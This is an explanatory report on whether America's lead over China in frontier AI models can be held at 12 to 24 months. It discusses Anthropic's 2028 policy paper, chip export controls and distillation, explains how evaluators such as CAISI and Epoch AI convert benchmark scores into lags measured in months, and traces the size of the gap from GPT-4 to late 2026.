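# Can a national AI lead of 12 to 24 months be sustained, and how would its durability be measured?

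## What does a national AI lead of 12 to 24 months mean, and who thinks it is possible?

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are in the United States and China, and the American companies are ahead. Observers usually measure this lead by how many months pass before a Chinese developer releases a model roughly as capable as an American one. In mid-2026, most estimates put the lead at well under a year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the American AI company released on 14 May, says it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States and its allies act.

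A national lead here means the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whichever companies made them. "National" is shorthand, since a handful of companies build these systems rather than governments. America's allies matter mainly as suppliers of chips and of the machines that make chips.

### Models, chips and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on enormous amounts of text and other data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both require computing power, or compute, which comes from specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia.

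Since 2022, the US government has restricted the sale to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chip companies and their customers have kept looking for what the rules still allow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described one example to the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025. The 2022 rules set a limit on a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then released the H800, a chip with slower connections that it could legally sell to China. Engineers found ways to train models despite the slower connections, and the US government closed the loophole in 2023.

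The leading American developers are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM), and ByteDance and MiniMax also compete. As recently as that 2025 interview, Amodei considered DeepSeek the only Chinese company that could make models at or near the frontier.

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify the trained parameters, and can run the model if they have the hardware. Moonshot posted the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, but Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, says the model is too large for an ordinary computer and needs data-center chips, nearly all of which are American.

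The big American companies don't release the weights of their best models, so outsiders can only send queries and read the replies. Those replies can still be used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions. A company can also send hundreds of thousands or millions of queries to a rival's model and train on the replies, though the American developers' terms of service forbid it. Anthropic calls this a "distillation attack", and in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

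### The argument for a longer lead

Anthropic's case comes down to five premises.

1. Compute is the main input to frontier AI. Talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but none of them makes up for a serious shortage of chips.
2. The United States and its allies have far more compute than China, and the gap appears to be widening.
3. Chinese developers have stayed close by getting around the shortage. They use American chips that smugglers bring in or that sit in data centers abroad, and they distill American models.
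4. Governments and companies can close both of these channels.
5. An advantage in compute then compounds. Researchers with more chips run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI models increasingly do some of that research themselves.

Anthropic had already emphasized chips in December 2025, when Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). The word "controllable" is important because Anthropic's argument requires that governments be able to control compute, even if other factors also matter.

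The paper gives no calculation that leads from its premises to the number. The nearest thing to one came two months later, when Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that the American lead averaged six to nine months and could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On those figures, distillation has halved the American lead. Ending it would bring the lead into the lower part of the 12-to-24-month range, and reaching the upper part would require something else, presumably chips. Chhabra's remark came with no method, so it shows how Anthropic thinks about the range but does little to support it.

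The premise most open to doubt is that both channels can be closed. Like Anthropic, McGuire wants stricter chip controls, but he thinks the United States probably cannot stop distillation completely. He would use the chip controls to make distillation less useful, since it replaces only part of the training process and a company without enough chips cannot carry out the rest. Anthropic says in passing that effective distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute. If they are right, the argument depends even more on the chip controls, which had a large gap when the paper came out. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not. In July the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

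Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects much more of the case. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, written about two weeks after the paper, he lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded, including China's dependence on distillation. He offers little evidence against that assumption. In his footnote, he discusses the harm that broad rules against distillation could do to American developers and Anthropic's own record with pirated books, but he does not establish how much Chinese models depend on American ones.

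His argument about time is stronger. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies by 2028, so a lead needs to last only a few years to be decisive. Ding replies that a year earlier Amodei's date was 2026 or 2027, and that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. The disagreement matters because Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers will probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to end by 2030 at the latest. On Ding's timetable, the concession matters, and so does the risk that export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner.

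Anthropic also stands to gain from what it recommends. It sells models in competition with the Chinese companies it describes, and it asks Washington to tighten chip controls, act against distillation, and support exports of American AI. In its favorable scenario, Chinese AI companies do not compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, an outcome with commercial as well as strategic value. This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence wherever the argument rests on Anthropic's word, especially about how much its rivals have copied. China's official press, which has an interest of its own, has criticized the company in Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

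### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic sets out two scenarios. In the favorable one, Washington has tightened the chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for that gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper, good-enough systems abroad.

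In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", so the second scenario, a gap of a few months in 2028, would be close to the present one. The first scenario would require a break with the past. Ding's objection that there are more than two possible futures applies here too, since Washington could tighten the controls and the lead could grow only from eight months to ten.

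The favorable scenario includes a testable prediction that when American companies release models in 2028 with a sudden jump in ability, China will have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The calendar years alone make this test too easy to pass, because a model released in December 2028 and matched in January 2029 would qualify with a lead of one month. The test therefore also has to require a lead of 12 to 24 months. The result depends on what counts as "similar", and nobody can score it before 2029.

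A trial run of this test is possible sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its example of a sudden jump, to selected partners. The model can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. At the end of July, McGuire still described open-weight models at that level as a future development. If the lead were already twelve months, no Chinese model, open-weight or not, would match Mythos Preview before April 2027.

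### What a long lead is supposed to buy

Some of the interest in long leads comes from people who worry about losing control of AI and want the leader to have time to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country two months ahead has no margin for safety and will race, while a country two years ahead can use part of its lead to slow down at the dangerous moments. Amodei used nearly the same figures in the 2025 interview, saying that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making sure its systems are safe.

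By September 2026, Amodei was calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead, through coordination among companies in democratic countries and later, if possible, with China. He also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Beijing dismissed the plan in those terms.

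A delay of a year or two is about as long as the whole lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028, and longer than the one it claims today. If only the democracies slowed down and China did not, the delay would use up the whole lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that even this delay would be too short. He thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, that the American lead "is nowhere near that long", and that a deal with China is therefore probably necessary.

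### Size, trend and durability

Anthropic's wording covers three separate properties of a lead: its size ("12-24 months"), its trend ("growing") and its durability ("lock in"). A durable lead is one that would survive a change in conditions. People arguing about the race often shift from one property to another.

McGuire estimates the lead at six to eight months, which is close to Chhabra's estimate. On the trend, he says that China is not falling further behind, though a lead can stay the same size for years while both sides improve very fast. Evidence about the trend is easy to misread. In December 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) argued that the Americans were pulling away again, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis no longer had a Chinese model in its top ten. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth. But the firm had overhauled its tests at the end of October, and the same model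 ranked fourth under the old ones. 祁 thinks the new tests expose a gap that the old ones missed. That may well be right, but then the gap existed before October, and the drop in ranking is evidence of how large it is, not of whether it is growing.

Durability is the hardest of the three to observe because it depends on events that have not happened. Suppose two countries each trail the leader by eight months. One has developed everything itself, and the other gets half of its progress from copying the leader. Any test of their models would show the same lag. If the leader blocks the copying, the copier falls further behind while the self-reliant country continues at the same pace. If the leader pauses, the self-reliant country catches up in about eight months, while the copier slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If either country steals the leader's weights, the lead over that country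 disappears the same day.

Two recent analyses start from this problem. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, distinguishes America's multiyear lead in compute from its lead of a few months in research and development. Parrack calls the American lead in AI "functionally illusory" for as long as a rival could take most of it overnight by distillation or theft. This overstates the present situation, since a country that is ahead can use its lead now,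 but it is a fair warning against planning on the lead, whether it is six months or 24.

### Models, adoption and distribution

A country can also lead in AI models while trailing in other parts of the AI race. Anthropic names four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and political resilience while the economy changes. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, divides the race into compute, models and applications. Anthropic fears that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Ding thinks the record suggests that China adopts technology more slowly, and calls this a "diffusion deficit". For instance, China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

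That dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on whose models were better and by how much. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important of its four fronts, and its figure of 12 to 24 months refers only to that front. The discussion below is about the lead in models.

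## How is a lead between AI developers expressed in months?

Evaluators estimate a lead in months from test results. They test many models, reduce each model's results to a capability score, and check how long ago the leader had the score that the follower has now. If a Chinese model released in July scores the same as an American model released in January, the lead is six months. Every step involves choices, and in July 2026 different choices put Moonshot's Kimi K3 anywhere from just over one month to about six months behind.

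### A common scale for different tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored as the percentage a model gets right. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them, so comparing models by their average scores would be misleading. Examiners have the same problem when students sit different exams. One solution is item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

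CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used the simplest form of IRT to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here *p* is the probability that a model completes a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher.

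Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them by finding the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce a table of how each model did on each task. Solving hard tasks raises a model's estimated capability, and a task counts as hard if only strong models solve it. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests are shared between them. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and gave each domain equal weight.

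Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), so a given rise in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds, as in chess Elo ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. If the DeepSeek model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If the DeepSeek model solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

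### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes another widely used scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explained the method behind it. They worked with each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula has one more parameter than CAISI's:

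score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%. The new parameter α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes *D*. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Scores climb slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard, but quickly if they are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can then do most of the others. CAISI's formula has no slope parameter, which amounts to assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

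The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It did not determine the scale's zero point or unit size, because adding the same number to every *C* and *D*, or doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every slope, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. A score is therefore meaningful only in relation to other scores on the index.

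Analysts plot each model's score against its release date only after the fit, which does not use dates. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A lag on the ECI is a kind of average, so a follower can be level with the leader in one skill and far behind in another. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, Kimi K3 ranked first on a web-page coding test but scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of the mathematics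 benchmark FrontierMath, where some American models score close to 90%.

### Percentages are not time

The 50-point gap between those two mathematics scores cannot be converted into months, and neither can the fact that the Chinese model scored less than half as much. Benchmark scores must fall between 0% and 100%, so they move slowly near both ends and fast in the middle, and how fast depends on the slope.

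Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the first gain takes 11 months and the second takes two and a half years.

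The same formula shows what happens to a fixed lead. Suppose the leader is always seven ECI points ahead, which is six months at the current pace:

| Follower and leader on the ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 142 and 149 | 33% and 68% | 43% and 57% |
| 160 and 167 | 96% and 99% | 76% and 85% |

On ARC-AGI, a six-month lead corresponds to a gap of 35 percentage points at first and 3 later, although the follower is still six months behind. CAISI's results show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by no more than three percentage points on three mathematics tests where both scored at least 96%, and by 34 points on a software test where neither was near the maximum score.

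### Looking backward and looking forward

Once every model has a score and a date, there are two ways to state a lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability.

Suppose a leader has 112 points at the start of 2026 and gains two points a month. On 1 July it has 124 points and the follower reaches 112. The backward-looking lag is six months, because the leader had 112 points in January. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach 124 points, which is six months if it gains two points a month and twelve if it gains one.

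Both lags convert the same 12-point capability gap into time. The backward-looking lag divides the gap by the leader's recent pace, and the forward-looking lag divides it by the follower's future pace. If the follower retraces the leader's path with a constant delay, the two lags are equal even while progress is speeding up. They differ when only one developer speeds up.

The two measures also differ when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the leader releases a model with 136 points on 2 July. The backward-looking lag is still six months, because the leader reached the follower's current score in January. But the gap has doubled to 24 points, so a follower that gains two points a month now needs a year to reach the leader's new score. The backward-looking lag will reflect the jump only as time passes and the follower fails to match it.

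Anthropic's prediction of how long China will need to match the American models of 2028 is about the forward-looking lag, while CAISI and Epoch publish the backward-looking one. A forward-looking lag can only be forecast until the follower catches up. *How far behind are open models* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1, which crossed several of the same test thresholds 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months are the forward-looking lag for September 2024 and the backward-looking lag for January 2025, but nobody could have measured them before January. Averaging the forward-looking lags of recent models gives too short a lag, because the average covers only models that a follower has already matched and so leaves out the longest lags.

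### Matching models or fitting lines

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely equals an earlier score of the leader exactly. One option is to match the follower's model with the leader's model that has the next score up or down. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the release date of the follower's model and *T* is the first date on which the leader had a score at least as high.

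Epoch AI has applied a similar rule to the United States and China for every day, not just release dates. It takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last time the leading American model was no better. Scores within one ECI point count as equal. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. On the scores Epoch published in September 2026, this rule gives a lag of 7.1 months on 15 July and 4.4 months on 16 July, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Anyone quoting a lag should therefore give the date or use an average over a longer period.

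The one-point tolerance also has large effects. Kimi K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from March. With a quarter of a point more, it would have counted as equal, and its lag would have been 2.8 months, measured from OpenAI's next record-setting release in late April. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026), a later Epoch AI analysis of open-weight models, instead counts a model as having matched the leader if the leader was not "significantly better". This rule accounts for measurement error, but the result still jumps whenever a model crosses the threshold.

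The alternative is to fit a straight line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes lines that start with OpenAI's o1 and include only models more capable than every earlier one from the same country. The lines smooth out chance variation in release dates, and their slopes show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But if a follower suddenly gets much better, its line will understate the improvement until several more models confirm it.

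Fitting a line also depends more on the scale than matching does. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the intervals comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a serious objection to saying that one gap in points is twice another, but it matters little for matching, which uses only the models' order and dates. If Epoch stretched the upper half of its scale, the models would stay in the same order, but a straight line might no longer fit.

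### Kimi K3 as a worked example

The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) tried both approaches in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, within days of Kimi K3's announcement. Epoch had not yet published a score for the model, so scaling01 calculated one from Epoch's and Moonshot's first results. The score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

On the ECI values of that time, this put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. The gap to 16 July is 5.3 months from the weaker model and 4.4 months from the stronger one. Kimi K3 was much closer to the weaker model, so scaling01's interpolated estimate was also 5.3 months. The fitted lines for the two countries were 6.1 months apart.

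scaling01 then repeated the exercise on the Artificial Analysis index, a weighted average of benchmark results that runs from 0 to 100. There Kimi K3 came third, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lag by neighboring models was 1.2 to 1.6 months, which are the 37 days since the release of Fable 5 and the 49 days since Claude Opus 4.8. The trend lines gave 2.9 months. scaling01 trusted this index less as a measure of general capability, partly because 58% of its weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems.

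Epoch later gave Kimi K3 an official score of 157.3, nearly two points above the preliminary one. The model still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, so the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged. Epoch's trend line for the American frontier passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lead of 5.1 months. This method compares Kimi K3's own score with the American trend line, whereas scaling01 compared a Chinese trend line with the American one.

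| Scale | Method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, preliminary | Neighboring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, preliminary | Two trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, official | Neighboring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, official | Score against the American trend line | 5.1 |
| Artificial Analysis | Neighboring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Two trend lines | 2.9 |

The official score cannot replace the preliminary one in a mixed list, because the scores being compared have to come from the same fit. Epoch fits all models together, so new results can shift the scores even of models that nobody has retested. Someone who looked up the preliminary 155.5 among the September scores would find it below GPT-5.3 Codex and get a lag of 5.3 to 7.1 months.

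Calculating the lag from the ECI with a different method changes the estimate by less than two months. Switching from the ECI to the Artificial Analysis index changes it by three months or more, so the content of the tests matters more here than the method of calculation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi used judgment to estimate a lag of at least four months, with a best guess of six, which is close to the ECI figure.

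scaling01 also made a forward-looking estimate. By converting Anthropic's own version of the index, scaling01 put Claude Mythos Preview at about 161 and then extended the Chinese trend line until it reached that score. The date was 7 March 2027, eleven months after the model's release, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. Moonshot's own, steeper trend gave a little under nine.

The same analysis found a backward-looking lag of about five months and a forward-looking lag of about eleven months, which is close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. Kimi K3 was far below Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview has no effect on the first figure, but it determines the second. The forecast depends on the assumption that Chinese models will keep improving along a straight line. But anyone who compares Anthropic's 12 months with a measured lag of five months is partly comparing two different quantities.

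### Turning uncertainty into months

At 14 points a year, the frontier gains one ECI point in about 26 days. An error of three points, which is typical for the best models, therefore corresponds to about two and a half months. The official 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the lower value in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so the uncertainty in this score alone allows a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months. Uncertainty in the American scores adds to this range, although the errors are not independent because Epoch estimates all the scores together.

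Fewer tests mean a wider interval. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testing bodies, had to base their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and they warned that the interval was larger than for other models.

One model's score can thus show whether the backward-looking lag had reached twelve months, though not whether the lead is five months or seven. A model twelve months behind the American trend in July 2026 would have scored about 149, more than five points below the bottom of Kimi K3's interval. On the ECI at least, the measurement is accurate enough to distinguish today's lead from the one Anthropic hopes for.

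But the number of months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, a seven-point gap equaled 14 months; at the current pace of 14 points a year, it equals six. This is why thezvi wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now". If the frontier speeds up again, the American lead could shrink in months while the capability gap grows.

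## How large has the American lead over China been since 2023?

Every model that has set a record on the ECI since 2023 has been American. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In Epoch's later scores, the lag varied within roughly that range up to the summer of 2026. In November a jump in American scores widened the gap in points, and the lag may have grown to about nine months.

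### GPT-4 and the 14-month lead

China's longest lag began on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. On the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4 has 126.2 points. The best Chinese model of 2023, Yi-34B, which the start-up 01.AI released in November, has 117.0.

Chinese developers caught up with GPT-4 in the late spring of 2024. DeepSeek-V2 came out on 7 May, almost 14 months after GPT-4, and scored 124.6. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B followed on 7 June with 125.3. Going by the dates, DeepSeek-V2 appears to have ended the 14-month lag in Epoch's study. However, Epoch counts models within one point of each other as tied, and on the newer scores only Qwen2-72B is that close to GPT-4. The error margins are several points wide, so either model could have been the first to match GPT-4. The first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 was Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, 18 months after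 GPT-4's release.

The United States has therefore had a lead of more than twelve months, and Chinese companies closed it. Catching up was unusually easy because the American frontier hardly moved for most of that time. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and according to Epoch AI no model since has led for even a third as long. Claude 3 Opus took the record in February 2024 by 0.3 points, so any Chinese model that matched GPT-4 had nearly matched everything the Americans had released up to that month. By Epoch's rule, the lag fell from almost 15 months to just over three on the day Alibaba released Qwen2-72B.

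The lead was also smaller in points than its length in months suggests. The day before that release, the best American model, GPT-4o, was 4.2 points ahead of the best Chinese one. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, though the lag was only about five months. At the current pace of 14 points a year, a twelve-month lead would be more than three times the 4.2-point lead that China took 14 months to close.

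### From DeepSeek R1 to the spring of 2026

DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, convinced many people that China had nearly caught up. It scored 139.7, three points below OpenAI's o1, which was five weeks old. Comparing R1 with the American record-setters just below and just above it, as with Kimi K3 earlier, gives a lag of 1.1 to 4.3 months. (This can fall below Epoch's minimum of four months because the scores are newer and the rule is slightly different.)

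Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, describes a much larger change. He says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months behind afterwards. The ECI doesn't support the first figure. GPT-4 was only 22 months old when DeepSeek's R1 came out, and Chinese developers had already matched it.

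*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), published in May by the security company Recorded Future, also estimated a short lag, of three to six months, and said that it was shrinking. The estimate combined benchmark results, the views of industry experts and Elo scores, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons. It still fit the evidence in July 2025, when a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series came within 3.3 to 3.8 months of the American frontier on the ECI.

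The lag then lengthened again. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind in November 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus was 7.8 to 9.7 months behind on 31 March 2026. A week later, Zhipu released GLM-5.1 and the lag dropped to between 4.6 and 6.0 months. GLM-5.1 scored only 1.5 points more than Qwen 3.6 Plus, well within the measurement error, but that was enough to pass two OpenAI models from the previous year.

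CAISI's best-known estimate, also from that spring, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. On the ECI, the same model was 8.5 to 10.4 months behind at its release. But DeepSeek no longer had China's highest score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only 5.0 to 6.4 months behind. CAISI's estimate is therefore a good one for DeepSeek but probably somewhat overstates the national lead.

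Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, said in its 2026 edition that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". According to China Daily, the best American model was ahead by 2.7% as of March, and American and Chinese models had traded first place in the rankings since early 2025. On the ECI, by contrast, American models had led throughout, and the gap in mid-March was 10.3 points, one of the widest since 2023. The best Chinese model was then seven to nine months behind.

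A difference of 2.7% can't settle this disagreement, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many months one model is behind another. Kimi K3's ECI score was only 3.2% below Claude Fable 5's, but that gap corresponded to about five months.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was nearly twice as large as DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model. Within days, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that the "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

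The article relied mainly on two rankings by the testing company Arena. In front-end coding, or building the parts of websites that users see, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. It also cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and companies would be able to run it on their own systems.

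This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old, so Kimi K3's win over it in the text ranking shows a short lag, not the end of the American lead. Only the coding result put Kimi K3 ahead of the newest American models. Axios made a stronger argument about business, that a slightly weaker model that costs much less can take customers from American companies even if they remain ahead technically. The article also acknowledged that Moonshot may have relied on distillation, that Chinese companies had smuggled chips, and that newer American models were on the way. Chow (2026) more carefully described the gap as narrowing in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

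The most detailed reply came from scaling01, whose calculation from the ECI put Kimi K3 about five months behind. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and its model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic ability. None tested cybersecurity, biology or handling very long texts, and none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, which Moonshot had left out, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old. scaling01 accepted that Kimi K3 was level with American models in coding and in writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, but not overall.

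scaling01 also suspected that the measured lag was too short. American companies tested their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which might add a month. They were also probably holding back finished models because of legal uncertainty about releasing systems with dangerous abilities. Had OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 by July, scaling01 argued, nobody would have been talking about China catching up. The large American gains of the following months fit this argument, though they don't show that the models were already finished in July.

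Two other Chinese companies soon beat China's record from before Kimi K3, however. DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash, released on 31 July, scored 154.4 on the ECI, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max reached 156.4 two days later, less than a point below Kimi K3. Three companies had passed the old record in under three weeks, so the gain is unlikely to be a lucky result for one model.

By September, the view that China was catching up had become common. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reported that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile", which implies that the United States was still ahead.

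Figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence and the ECI both show the American lead narrowing after May 2026, but they differ on the months before. Bloomberg put the performance gap at 15% early in 2026, about 9% in May and around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported the last figure as the lowest on record. The ECI gap grew slightly from 6.9 points in late January to 8.2 points when Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May, then fell to 5.2 points by mid-July.

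### The lead at the end of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter gave it 174 points on the ECI, five more than the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts both models at the top of the index. The American record had risen by 11.5 points in the five months since Fable 5, about twice the usual pace.

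The best Chinese score is less certain. Kimi K3's 157.3 was the highest up to early August, but DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have since released newer models, including V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4. A lead calculated from Kimi K3 is therefore an upper limit. A second calculation can assume that the best Chinese score kept rising after July by 14 points a year, the long-run American pace.

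| Best Chinese score on 9 November | Gap to Claude Fable 5.2 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 157.3, no gain since Kimi K3 | 16.7 points | about 9 months |
| 161.8, gain of 14 points a year | 12.2 points | about 5 months |

Each lag is calculated from the date when the American trend line passed the Chinese score. The gaps are approximate because the Chinese and American figures come from different editions of the index.

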